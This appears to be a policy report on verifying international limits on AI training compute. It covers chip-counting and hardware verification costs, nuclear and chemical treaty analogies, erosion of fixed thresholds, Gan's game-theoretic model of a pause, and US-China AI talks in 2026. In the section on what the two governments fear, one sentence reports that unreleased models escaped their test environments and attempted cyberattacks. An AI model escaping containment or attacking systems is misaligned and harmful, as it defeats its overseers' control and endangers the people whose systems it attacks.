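The run takes 14.6 days at 50 percent utilisation and 18.3 days at 40 percent, so one week is a minimum for 16-bit arithmetic. One week could also be realistic for a run in 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 performs about twice as fast. The draft counts each 8-bit operation in full, so the chips would need 7.3 days at 50 percent utilisation.

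The difference between one week and two and a half hardly affects the treaty. By the same calculation, at 40 percent utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, a group of chips at the 16-chip limit would take about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so it could not easily break the main ban. It would take only six months to reach 10^23, the limit for further training of existing models. Five such groups working together could reach 10^24 in about a year. The draft forbids owners to link small groups in this way, but inspectors would have to detect the link. The 80 H100s needed would have cost only about $2.5 million in 2025.

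### Time and cost

The methods differ greatly in how soon states could use them.

| Method | Time before states could use it | Cost or other requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and installing cameras | None | Inspectors and access to the sites |
| Remote location checks in software | Short, with some engineering work | Less than $1 million over several years |
| FlexHEG processor added to existing chips | Less than two years to design and test one version, plus installation | Access to the chips |
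| Re-running samples of the work | Unknown, because researchers still need to make it secure | A group of computers that both sides trust |
| Operation counters built into new chips | 18 months to four years to develop, then four years to spread widely | Cooperation from leading chip companies |

The location estimate covers several dozen servers that would exchange signals with the chips. The figures above also give a rough cost for re-running. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 7,900 chip-years at 40 percent utilisation, so repeating 6 percent of it within a year would take about 470 chips. At the draft treaty's 2025 price of $500,000 for 16 chips, these would cost about $15 million. The secure building, guards and power would add to this.

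If chip companies began to develop built-in counters at the end of 2026, the counters would be in wide use between the middle of 2032 and the end of 2034. Ansari points out that the methods a treaty needs most are also the least mature. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes more optimistically that states could verify rules for AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. The two views are partly compatible, because a treaty doesn't need to wait for new chips if inspectors can add equipment to existing ones. But Ansari's assessment is a reason to doubt that the first such equipment would withstand an attack by a state.

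Funding and testing could shorten the wait. Baker and colleagues recommend pilot projects and tests in which experts try to defeat the equipment. On 28 July 2026, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support work on tools for pacing AI development, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Amodo makes hardware for this kind of research, so it would benefit from that support.

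Scher and Thiergart think states can often rely on physical access until better technology is ready. A government that wanted an agreement soon would have to admit more inspectors and accept a greater risk to its secrets. If the inspectors still couldn't tell what some chips were doing, Koopmanschap and Barten propose, as a last resort, switching those chips off and checking that they stay off. This needs no new technology, but it can be expensive. Switching off a data centre with 32,000 H100s would leave about $1 billion worth of chips idle, at the 2025 price.

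## How well do the nuclear and chemical precedents fit AI chips, and how long could a limit last?

Supporters of a compute limit often compare AI chips with materials that weapons inspectors already track. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes that governments treat advanced chips like enriched uranium, because the amount of compute strongly affects what an AI model can do, just as the amount of nuclear material affects the force of an explosion. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) likens AI training to uranium enrichment because both need an input that is hard to produce and take place in large installations that outsiders can detect.

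### Uranium, chemicals and chips

The table compares chips with fissile material (uranium or plutonium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction) and with the chemicals listed in the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules.

| | Fissile material | Scheduled chemicals | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Scarcity** | Weapons-usable material is rare and hard to make | Many are ordinary industrial goods | Hard to make, but about 20 million advanced ones exist |
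| **Makers** | Mines and nuclear plants in many countries | Chemical plants in dozens of countries | One company makes about 90 percent of the most advanced chips |
| **Visibility** | Gives off radiation, and enrichment scatters particles | Instruments can identify them in a sample | No comparable trace, though large data centres need conspicuous power and cooling |
| **Civilian value** | High for reactor fuel, low for weapons-grade material | High for most, low for nerve agents | High, and the same chip serves every purpose |
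| **Owners** | Mostly governments and closely licensed companies | Mostly private companies | Mostly private companies |
| **Growth** | Slow | Slow | Compute used in the largest training runs has doubled about every six months |
| **Does the amount predict the danger?** | Yes, since 8 kg of plutonium is roughly one weapon | Partly, since a war takes tonnes but a murder takes grams | Less each year, as training becomes more efficient |

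The best reason to think that states could control chips is that few companies make them. Baker counts this as an advantage over uranium, but he finds no obvious equivalent of the particles that reveal a secret enrichment plant. Chips are closer to chemicals than to uranium in their civilian value and private ownership, which is mildly encouraging because chemical companies have tolerated inspectors for almost three decades.

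Training also doesn't use up chips the way a bomb uses up its uranium or plutonium, so the same chips can do one run after another. Chips are more like centrifuges, whose output depends on how many there are and how long they run. A country with a large, lawful stock of chips therefore always has the means to carry out a forbidden run. The counterpart of bomb material would be the finished model, a file that anyone who has it can copy. Sastry and colleagues, in one of the 43 works reviewed in Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), point out that releasing a trained model has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls on hardware.

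### Baker's case for qualified optimism

In 2023 Baker argued that, with certain preparations, states could make the main problems of verifying rules on large-scale AI training no harder than those they had already managed in nuclear arms control. He listed governments' objections to nuclear inspections, then looked for cases in which states had accepted inspections despite equal or greater difficulties.

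A government may want to keep the locations of its data centres secret, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear missile bases were. States have also let inspectors work close to secret centrifuges and covered warheads.

**Cost.** Baker estimated how many chips inspectors would have to examine each year. If a violation requires M of the world's N chips, and inspectors want a probability p of finding at least one of them, the number to examine is roughly:

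ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − M/N)

He deliberately assumed 2.5 billion chips, far more than existed. For a 90 percent chance of catching a violation that used 10,000 of them, inspectors would have to examine about 580,000. By his estimate, the International Atomic Energy Agency checks roughly 165,000 items a year, including seals. With the recent count of 20.2 million advanced chips, the same formula gives a sample of only about 4,700. The calculation works for registered chips that have gone missing or that someone has tampered with, but it doesn't help inspectors find chips that nobody registered.

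AI inspections have little precedent in law or practice, but nuclear inspections also started small. The first safeguards covered only research reactors. They expanded during the 1960s to cover all of a state's declared facilities, and in the 1990s many states also accepted checks for undeclared ones. Likewise, the superpowers let inspectors into intermediate-range missile sites before they opened their long-range missile bases.

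Baker's conclusion depends on two preparations. Researchers must develop secure and affordable ways to check chips without exposing what the chips are computing, and states must set up a limited inspection system early, with rules that they can easily strengthen. Most of the technical difficulty is in developing the checks, and engineers have not yet shown that these would withstand an attack by a state. Baker also assumes that the rules cover only very large projects and that developers can't get around them by using ordinary consumer chips.

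The history of safeguards supports the second preparation, but it also shows that the process can be slow. More than three decades passed between the first safeguards and the Additional Protocol, and members agreed to the protocol only after Iraq had come close to building a bomb. The parties to an AI agreement might not have that long to learn from its failures.

### What the critics say

Andersson Sundén and colleagues, who favour building on arms control experience, name three ways in which the comparison with AI falls short.

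The first is that AI chips have more varied uses. Sarin has no civilian use, they write, whereas the same chips can train both medical models and cyberweapons, so inspectors would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous. But sarin is the example that best supports their contrast. Phosgene is used both to make plastics and as a poison gas, and chemical inspectors have learned to deal with it. A compute threshold that applied to every large run would also mean inspectors didn't have to judge capabilities.

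Staffing an AI inspectorate would be another problem. Nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The chemical weapons organisation also loses experienced staff because it limits their employment to seven years. At ordinary inspectors' salaries, an AI inspectorate could probably hire people to count chips and check seals, but it would struggle to hire people who could spot deception in training code.

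The third concern Andersson Sundén and colleagues raise is how fast AI changes. The chemical inspection procedures of 1997 still largely work because the weapons have hardly changed, but AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months, so negotiators would have to keep revising the procedures for AI. Andersson Sundén and colleagues would rely mainly on continuous monitoring of power use, chip exports and cloud computing. They also want unusual compute use to trigger an inspection automatically, because governments have been reluctant to demand challenge inspections.

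Other critics in Hatz's review stress that AI is software, that private companies lead its development, and that governments don't agree about its dangers as they did about nuclear weapons after Hiroshima. Hatz replies that nuclear history can be useful even where AI is different, for example by helping negotiators spot proposals that are likely to fail. That is a good reason to study the history, but it doesn't make a copy of the nuclear agency any more likely to work.

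In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre observe that arms control succeeds most often with weapons that aren't especially valuable. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible than chemical ones, yet governments have widely condemned chemical weapons while global nuclear disarmament remains out of reach. They think this is because nuclear weapons are uniquely useful politically. Many armed forces expect AI to transform war, which will make them reluctant to limit it. Still, Lamberth and Scharre consider large-scale compute an attractive target for controls, because a cheat must gather so many chips that controls can work even if some chips get through.

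### Did nuclear restraint depend on mutual vulnerability?

By the late 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other, so neither could hope to gain much by pulling ahead. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz also reviews, argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once both superpowers were this vulnerable. They contrast it with the Baruch Plan of 1946, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected that plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. Boudreaux and colleagues doubt that the major powers will reach a broad agreement on AI until they share an idea of what stability between AI powers would look like.

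If an AI lead could be decisive, the objection is serious, because a state that expected to win the race would have little reason to stop, and a state behind in it would fear that a freeze would make its weakness permanent.

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that AI rivals may be vulnerable to each other too, because each could sabotage the other's data centres, and that this threat could deter a bid for dominance. But a nuclear power can be fairly sure that some of its missiles would get through, whereas a government can't be sure of finding and disabling a secret AI project. A shared danger from AI itself could also make both sides vulnerable, provided both governments believed in it.

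The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 are a partial counterexample to the objection. The great powers limited battleships, which they valued highly, even though none of them could have destroyed the others quickly. But battleships took years to build, so no power had to fear that a rival would suddenly gain a decisive lead.

### Why a fixed threshold weakens

Before the First World War, European states banned poison gas only when it was delivered in projectiles. Lamberth and Scharre point out that Germany technically complied with the ban when it released chlorine from canisters at Ypres. A compute threshold has a similar weakness, because it limits one way of making a powerful AI model and developers may find others.

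Algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed to reach a given capability, by a factor of 3 to 60 each year according to estimates cited in *The Closing Window* (2026). The table applies this range to a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP to reach today. It gives the time until a hidden site could reach that capability with a run of about ten months, using H100 chips at 40 percent of top speed.

| Hidden chips | Compute in about ten months (FLOP) | Wait if the requirement falls 3 times a year | Wait if it falls 60 times a year |
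|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10^26 | None | None |
| 1,000 | 10^25 | 2.1 years | 7 months |
| 100 | 10^24 | 4.2 years | 13 months |
| 10 | 10^23 | 6.3 years | 20 months |

Satellites can't reliably find a site with 1,000 chips, and ten chips would fit inside a small office. So even on the slowest estimate, a determined state could get around a fixed limit within a few years, using hardware that is very hard to find. In the extreme case described in *The Closing Window*, a single consumer chip would be enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, and controls on compute would probably no longer be feasible.

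A limit on training might slow this progress, but perhaps not by much. According to *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), only very tight caps on compute would slow algorithmic progress dramatically. If so, researchers could keep finding ways to train with less compute by running experiments below the limit.

A compute threshold keeps some value as training becomes more efficient, because the efficiency gains help large projects as well as small ones. A state that broke the limit and used a hundred times more compute than its rival would still expect a better model. The limit could therefore keep either side from gaining a large lead for some time, even after it no longer kept dangerous models out of reach.

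Developers usually train a large model in one place because the chips have to exchange so much data. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) describes a family of methods called DiLoCo, which compress these exchanges. In theory, the chips could then work together over connections of less than 100 megabits per second, about 4,000 times slower than the links in a modern data centre. A developer could spread a run over many small sites, and an investigator who found one of them might be unable to prove that it was part of a larger run. The developer would still need as many chips in total, so a register of chips would work better than a search for large buildings.

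**Computation after training.** A developer can get better results from a finished model by letting it reason for longer or by running it many times. If a model solves a hard problem in 5 percent of attempts and someone can recognise a correct answer, 50 attempts have a 92 percent chance of producing at least one. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP can match the most advanced ones in this way. Lamberth and Scharre considered training the best stage at which to control compute, because using a finished model takes far less. That reasoning is weaker if extra compute after training can replace some of the training. A second threshold for compute used after training wouldn't fully solve the problem, because efficiency improves at that stage too.

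Developers can also build on existing models by training a small model on a larger one's answers (distillation) or by adapting a finished model (fine-tuning). Ansari says fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of the original training compute.

### Keeping the threshold up to date

The obvious remedy is to lower the threshold as training becomes more efficient. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests that an expert panel regularly revise it and that regulators be able to act on the revisions quickly. In the European Union, for example, the Commission can change the AI Act's thresholds without a full vote of Parliament.

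The nuclear agency's experience supports this kind of delegation. Baker notes that its members could approve some changes, such as the use of new technology in inspections, by majority vote. Changes that national legislatures had to ratify took years longer, and fewer states adopted them. But the European Commission makes rules for companies, not for a rival power. The United States and China would each probably want a veto over revisions, and the side that expected to lose more from a lower threshold could refuse it.

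Lower thresholds also require closer inspection, because a developer can exceed them with less unexplained computing time. If the compute needed for a dangerous model fell tenfold each year, a limit of 10^26 FLOP would have to fall to 10^24 within two years. Inspectors would then have to account for almost all of a large data centre's computing time.

The Chemical Weapons Convention can cover a new poison without revision, because it bans poisons by their purpose and uses its schedules of listed chemicals mainly to guide inspectors. A compute treaty could likewise ban a dangerous kind of AI model and use a compute threshold only to decide which training runs to inspect. The parties would then have to agree on which models are dangerous, a question they could avoid by simply limiting compute.

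### Gan's model of a pause

An agreement can also weaken because computing power keeps growing while it is in force. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in which two countries stop developing more capable AI but continue safety research and keep adding chips. Gan uses the model to examine proposals such as Plan A, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, in which the United States and China would pause in 2035 and restart in 2040.

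One country, the leader, starts six months ahead of the other, the follower. If the follower secretly resumes development, it advances through its own research and through diffusion, or learning from what the leader has already done. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the follower gets closer. This is why the follower needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, even though it starts only six months behind.

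During the pause the gap stays the same, but the follower's chips multiply. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, and that four times the compute makes research twice as fast. A simplified version of his model, with constant speeds, shows the effect:

Catch-up time = ln(1 + u) / δ

Here u is the speed of diffusion divided by the speed of the follower's own research when it starts to cheat, and δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month.

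1. At the start of the pause, u is about 3.9 and δ about 0.132, so catch-up takes ln(4.9) ÷ 0.132, or 12 months.
2. After 24 months compute has grown 16-fold, so the follower's own research is four times as fast.
3. Diffusion is no faster, because the gap hasn't changed. So u falls to 3.9 ÷ 4, or about 0.98.
4. Catch-up now takes ln(1.98) ÷ 0.132, or about 5.2 months.

In Gan's full model, where research also speeds up as AI improves, the leader's response window is 5.74 months. The window has shrunk by more than half, even though the leader appears to be as far ahead as ever. Gan measures it from the moment the cheating starts, so any delay in detection leaves less time to respond.

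### What would keep both countries in the agreement?

Gan gives each country the following payoffs, which form a prisoner's dilemma.

| | The rival pauses | The rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| **Advance** | 3.2 | 1.0 |

The payoffs reflect an assumed 10 percent chance of an AI catastrophe if both countries pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Each country also cares about how much control it will have afterwards. If monitors catch a cheating country in time, its rival restarts and the cheater's payoff is 1.0 instead of 3.2.

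An agreement has to meet two conditions. In both, m is the intensity of monitoring, measured as the average number of times per month it would expose a cheat, and w is the response window in months.

A cheat escapes detection throughout the window with probability e^(−mw), so its expected payoff is 1.0 + 2.2e^(−mw). Compliance yields 2.5, which is at least as good as cheating when m is at least 0.383/w.

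**Participation.** Monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27m. A country will join only if this is no more than its gain from mutual restraint, 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5, so m can be at most 0.0556.

Both conditions can hold only if w is at least 0.383 ÷ 0.0556, or 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window.

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Cost of enough monitoring to deter cheating | Is it below the gain of 1.5? |
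|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | No |

The window reaches 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, monitoring could still deter cheating, but it would cost the two countries more than the agreement is worth to them. The next table shows how the last workable month changes with Gan's assumptions.

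| Assumption | Last month in which cooperation is possible |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never possible |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries carry out the same safety research and verify it | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader but is still six months behind | Never possible |

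The model covers cheating that starts no later than month 31.8. A follower that started after that would not catch up before the leader restarted at month 36, when the pause is due to end.

The last row matters most for closely matched rivals. A follower with the leader's compute would need only 4.4 months to catch up, even at the start of the pause. Halving the cost of monitoring would lower the critical window to 3.45 months, so an agreement could at least begin. If the two countries were equally capable, one that cheated would be ahead immediately, so an agreement could work only if a small lead was not decisive. Cooperation would be possible until month 12.4 if a decisive advantage required a 12-month lead, but it would never be possible if six months were enough.

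### How far to trust the numbers

Gan's calibration is illustrative, so month 18.9 is not a forecast of how long a treaty would last. The six-month lead and 12-month catch-up time come from the AI Futures Project's judgements, and Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring himself. The more robust result is that the response window shrinks as compute grows, which holds in every version of the model that starts with a window.

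Deterrence in the model is also weaker than most governments would accept. At the start of the pause, the minimum monitoring needed to make cheating unprofitable on average has only a 32 percent chance of catching a cheat in time. A government that insisted on at least an even chance would need m to be at least 0.0578, slightly more than either country would agree to.

The threat to restart can also fail because a race is too dangerous for the leader. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the risks are much higher, and a race has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. At first, the leader would rather stay paused than join a race, even after catching the follower cheating. Its threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research have made a race less dangerous. At the original monitoring cost, cooperation is then possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

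Gan also leaves out the security risks of transparency, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle to arms control. His monitoring cost covers only resources, not the secrets inspectors might learn. In his example, he assumes a monitoring cost of 27 per unit, and an agreement can't start if it exceeds 47. If exposed secrets raised the cost by three-quarters, neither country would join. The model also omits false alarms, which could make cooperation even harder, and regular renewal of the agreement, which could make it easier.

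The window shrinks as compute grows, so the parties could stop it shrinking by freezing their stocks of chips as well as their training runs. They would give up much more under this agreement, because companies use the same chips to serve their customers, and a freeze would also hold back AI services that have nothing to do with the race.

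## Would a first move by the United States or China change the other's incentives?

Neither the United States nor China has publicly offered the other a limit on training compute. In September 2026 they held a first dialogue on AI as part of wider trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). President Xi Jinping then visited Washington, and on 25 September the White House announced that the two countries had agreed to a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" ("super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI) and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

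China's State Council confirmed both the next day but kept the name AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which also differ slightly on timing. The White House expected the next exchange "by November 2026" and the State Council "in November 2026".

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads for the United States, said he wanted each side to be able to warn the other promptly of serious incidents. He also expected them to compare ways of testing advanced models before release (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the meeting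 includes that agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

It is unclear whether the exchange due in November took place. MacCarthy (2026), in *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track*, expected it just before the Shenzhen meeting. But on 24 November Gilad Abiri, writing in the Chinese outlet Caixin, still described it as set for that month, and Taiwan's United Daily News gave the date as the 27th. News coverage up to 3 December does not appear to include any account of the exchange or of a postponement.

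### Why this is not yet arms control

War on the Rocks (2026) describes the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that help rivals communicate and avoid escalating by accident. They don't restrict AI development or change the balance of power, and they have no verification or enforcement. The best-known precedent is the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis. The United States used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation. Such measures are easy to abandon. In 2023, Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement.

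A government that intends to race loses nothing by agreeing to an incident channel, so agreement is weak evidence of its intentions. Its use of the channel could be stronger evidence. If China or the United States promptly reported an embarrassing accident in one of its own laboratories, the disclosure would hurt it, and its rival would learn that the danger was real and that the other government admitted it.

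The dialogue takes place within the two countries' trade negotiations, so the officials who discuss AI risks also argue about tariffs and chips. They can more easily trade concessions on one subject for concessions on another, but a trade quarrel can also hold up the AI talks. In a video call with Bessent on 6 November, Vice Premier He Lifeng's side expressed "serious concern" about recent American trade restrictions, according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2026).

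### If the leader slows down

Bessent himself thinks American laboratories must keep their technological lead, which he calls the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Many Americans who oppose a pause similarly argue that if the United States stopped, China would carry on, catch up and then take the lead. This argument assumes that China prefers racing alone to mutual restraint, as in the prisoner's dilemma or deadlock, and that the United States would lose a great deal by being overtaken. In Gan's model, with its starting values and constant research speeds, a leader six months ahead would lose about two-fifths of its lead by pausing for three months.

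American companies say that Chinese developers keep up partly through distillation. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that Anthropic says it observed nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models linked to suspected distillation. Anthropic attributed them to developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI, but Moonshot has denied that distillation explains the performance of its Kimi K3 model. If the accusations are right, they support the fear that China would catch up more than the fear that it would overtake. A developer that learns from a better model can close much of the gap once the leader stops, but then it has no better model to copy and must do the research itself.

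The argument would be wrong if Chinese developers slowed down during an American pause, or if they kept going but stopped gaining on American developers well before drawing level. A short pause could test this, though observers might mistake a delay caused by something else for restraint. Z.AI's next flagship model was behind schedule in November, and Moonshot expected longer gaps between its releases, but people familiar with the companies blamed blocked distillation and American chip restrictions.

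Even if the argument is right, it applies only to restraint that China doesn't match, so it gives the United States no reason to refuse a limit that both countries follow and can verify.

### What do the two governments fear?

Supporters of an agreement think both governments could come to see mutual restraint as the best outcome, because an AI accident would hurt the winner of a race too. They would then be in a stag hunt, where each side prefers restraint if it expects the other to show it, and a believable first move could be enough to bring the other side along. There is some evidence of shared fear. In a 2021 position paper, China warned that military AI could deepen strategic miscalculation and escalate conflicts. War on the Rocks mentions a false, AI-generated intelligence report that nearly "started a war" between the two countries in the spring of 2026. In the United States, the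 leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for slower development in September, after unreleased models escaped from their test environments and attempted cyberattacks.

Only some of these fears are reasons to limit training. A government that worries about a machine launching missiles can keep a person in charge of them and still train as large a model as it likes. Bessent said the understanding on military decisions had "nothing to do with competition". The fear of losing control of an advanced model is a reason for a compute limit only if leaders would rather have both countries stop than have their own win. Little that either government has said in public suggests they would. Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's latest five-year plan calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology. In Shenzhen, Trump rejected "any form of globalist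 regulation" of AI, although Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report in which he said both leaders wanted regulations.

If a government had a near-disaster in its own laboratories and then sped up when its rival paused, that would be strong evidence against the stag hunt interpretation. If a government held back its best model for safety reasons, without being asked and to its own disadvantage, that would be evidence for the interpretation.

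Chinese officials usually place AI safety within a broader call for stable relations. In Shenzhen, Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it always under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Wu Xinbo, a dean at Fudan University, told the newspaper that officials should put the presidents' earlier understandings into practice. After a new American rule on chips, He Weiwen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, said the United States needed to deal with the "negative factors it has introduced". At the dinner where Bessent spoke, China's ambassador, Xie Feng, asked both countries to make cooperation the main theme and handle their differences properly (ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026)).

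None of these remarks concerns a limit on training compute, and experts quoted in state media rarely depart from official policy. The remarks do suggest that China would ask for relief from chip controls early in any negotiation. Abiri proposes a more modest next topic, the steps developers must take before they release a system. Both governments could agree to such steps without slowing down, so they would be easier to accept than a compute limit, but each government would learn less about the other.

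### Do both sides want stability?

Trachtenberg (2025) argues that America's adversaries do not share its goal of stability. If China cares only about its position relative to the United States, no bargain can end the deadlock between them, because whatever improves an agreement for China worsens it for the United States. China would then negotiate only to gain time or an advantage. Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese scholar quoted in *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), interprets the Shenzhen summit this way, saying that Beijing's goal was "to keep dragging things out and keep talking".

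Both governments publicly say they want "strategic stability". They seem to mean calm and predictable relations rather than a situation in which neither side has a reason to strike first. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, said on 1 December that the United States sought stability and was not trying to strangle China, but that it insisted on a "favorable balance of power" in the region (The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026)). Both governments could sincerely want stability and still disagree about whether China should be allowed to catch up. A Chinese sceptic could also use Colby's words to make Trachtenberg's argument about the United States.

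The Soviet biological weapons programme and Russia's banned missile show that some rivals sign treaties and cheat. But the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, compared with 846 for the United States, and let American inspectors live beside a missile factory. A state that rejected stability on principle would have been unlikely to do that. China would provide the strongest evidence against Trachtenberg's view of its own case if it admitted inspectors to its data centres on terms that gave it no special advantage. The view would be much more plausible if China won relief from chip controls during the talks and then refused any inspection.

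### An offer combined with a threat

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, assume that China will not agree to a slower pace if this leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. One way to throttle a rival's AI development is to restrict its access to chips. The United States could therefore change the deadlock that their assumption describes.

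In the deadlock payoffs used earlier, China gets 3 if both countries race and 2 if both stop while it is behind. Suppose the United States makes an offer that raises the value of the agreement to China by s, perhaps by selling it chips for civilian use or letting it catch up in stages, and also threatens restrictions that would lower China's payoff from a continuing race by t. China would then do better if both stopped than if both raced, provided s + t is greater than 1.

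1. China gains from signing if 2 + s is more than 3 − t, so s + t must be more than 1.
2. Once it has signed, it can still cheat and get 4 in each period until the United States finds out, then 3 − t in every later period.
3. If the United States discovers cheating after n periods, compliance is worthwhile when δⁿ is at least (2 − s)/(1 + t), where δ is China's discount factor.

An offer and a threat worth 0.5 each would make China indifferent about signing. But the fraction in the third step would then equal 1, so China would gain by cheating unless the United States discovered it immediately. If the offer and the threat were worth 1 each, the deadlock would become an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. With a discount factor of 0.9, the United States would then have up to six periods to discover cheating. The offer, the threat or both must therefore be larger to keep China from cheating than to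 make it indifferent about signing.

The numbers are invented, but the argument does not depend on them. It assumes that China objects to being permanently behind, rather than to stopping at all. If China refused even an agreement that let it catch up, that assumption would be wrong, or at least too weak. The assumption would also fail if China accepted a freeze while still behind, because the United States would then not have needed a threat.

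### Export controls as leverage

The United States tightened its restrictions just as the two presidents met. A rule it issued on 16 November, which took effect on the 19th, requires certain overseas data centres to get permission before renting large amounts of advanced computing power to companies headquartered in China. Some data centres that already rent to such companies must get permission by 17 February 2027, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

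The Institute for Progress, a Washington research group, estimated that rented overseas data centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7 percent. If China lost both, it would have about 60 percent of the expected total, and the same amount of training would take about 1.7 times as long. Moonshot, which relies heavily on overseas providers, expects the gap between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to a year or more if it loses all access to them. So the United States can probably make it a good deal harder for some Chinese developers to race.

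That gives it leverage only if China can change the outcome by agreeing to a limit. In the calculation above, if the restrictions stay in place whatever China does, they lower the value of the agreement and the race equally, and China gains nothing by signing. The American government has not offered to lift the November rule in exchange for a compute limit. Bessent presented the rule as a way to make sure that "proper chip restrictions are in place".

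An offer to lift the restrictions might also be hard to believe, because Chinese leaders would have to wonder whether the president could deliver the chips he promised. Bessent had publicly criticised the Commerce Department over a suspected smuggling case, and the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule that the Commerce Department issued. MacCarthy describes a bipartisan consensus for stricter controls. Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's Commerce Ministry, said Beijing recognised that American agencies had "different practices" and was showing "some patience" (Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*).

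The leverage may also shrink over time. MacCarthy argues that export controls push China towards self-sufficiency, and that its leaders prefer a temporary gap in capability to permanent dependence on the United States. Bessent himself has pointed out that Chinese companies are ordering few of the Nvidia H200 chips they are allowed to buy, although he thinks China's own chip industry is many years behind. Paul Triolo, a consultant who spoke to VOA, called 2027 "a critical year" for learning whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs. If better Chinese chips cut the threat in the example from 1 to 0.5, the United States would have to detect cheating within three periods instead of six. Verification would also be harder, because inspectors would have to register chips from Chinese factories as well as from TSMC.

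Controls that keep China short of chips also make a pause easier to enforce but harder for China to accept. In Gan's model, a pause can't work if a follower six months behind has as much compute as the leader. But restricting China's compute makes a pause more like the permanent second place that Goldstein and Salib expect China to reject. An agreement might have to let China gain compute slowly, under inspection, and the United States would have to accept less time to respond in return.

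China has its own leverage through export restrictions on gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in chips and military equipment. Its Commerce Ministry said the new rule violated the presidents' understandings and warned of countermeasures, but a few days later it extended a pause on those restrictions. American pressure therefore doesn't always end cooperation, though this case doesn't show that pressure can produce a compute limit, because the United States hadn't asked for one. Beijing may also have had other reasons for patience. Xi faces a leadership congress in 2027, he was due to meet Trump again in December, and the trade truce runs until 10 January (Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

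### Four ways to go first

A government could start the process with any of several first moves. The table uses the prisoner's dilemma payoffs, in which a state gets 2 if both race and 1 if it alone holds back.

| First move | What the state gives up before its rival acts | Its payoff if the rival never joins | What the rival learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral pause | All training above the limit | 1 | A lot, because the pause is costly |
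| Conditional pledge | Nothing | 2 | Little, unless inspections come with it |
| Ratification with delayed entry into force | Little, apart from the duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose | 2 | Something, if ratification took a hard domestic fight |
| Simultaneous entry into force | Nothing | 2 | Little until both are ready |

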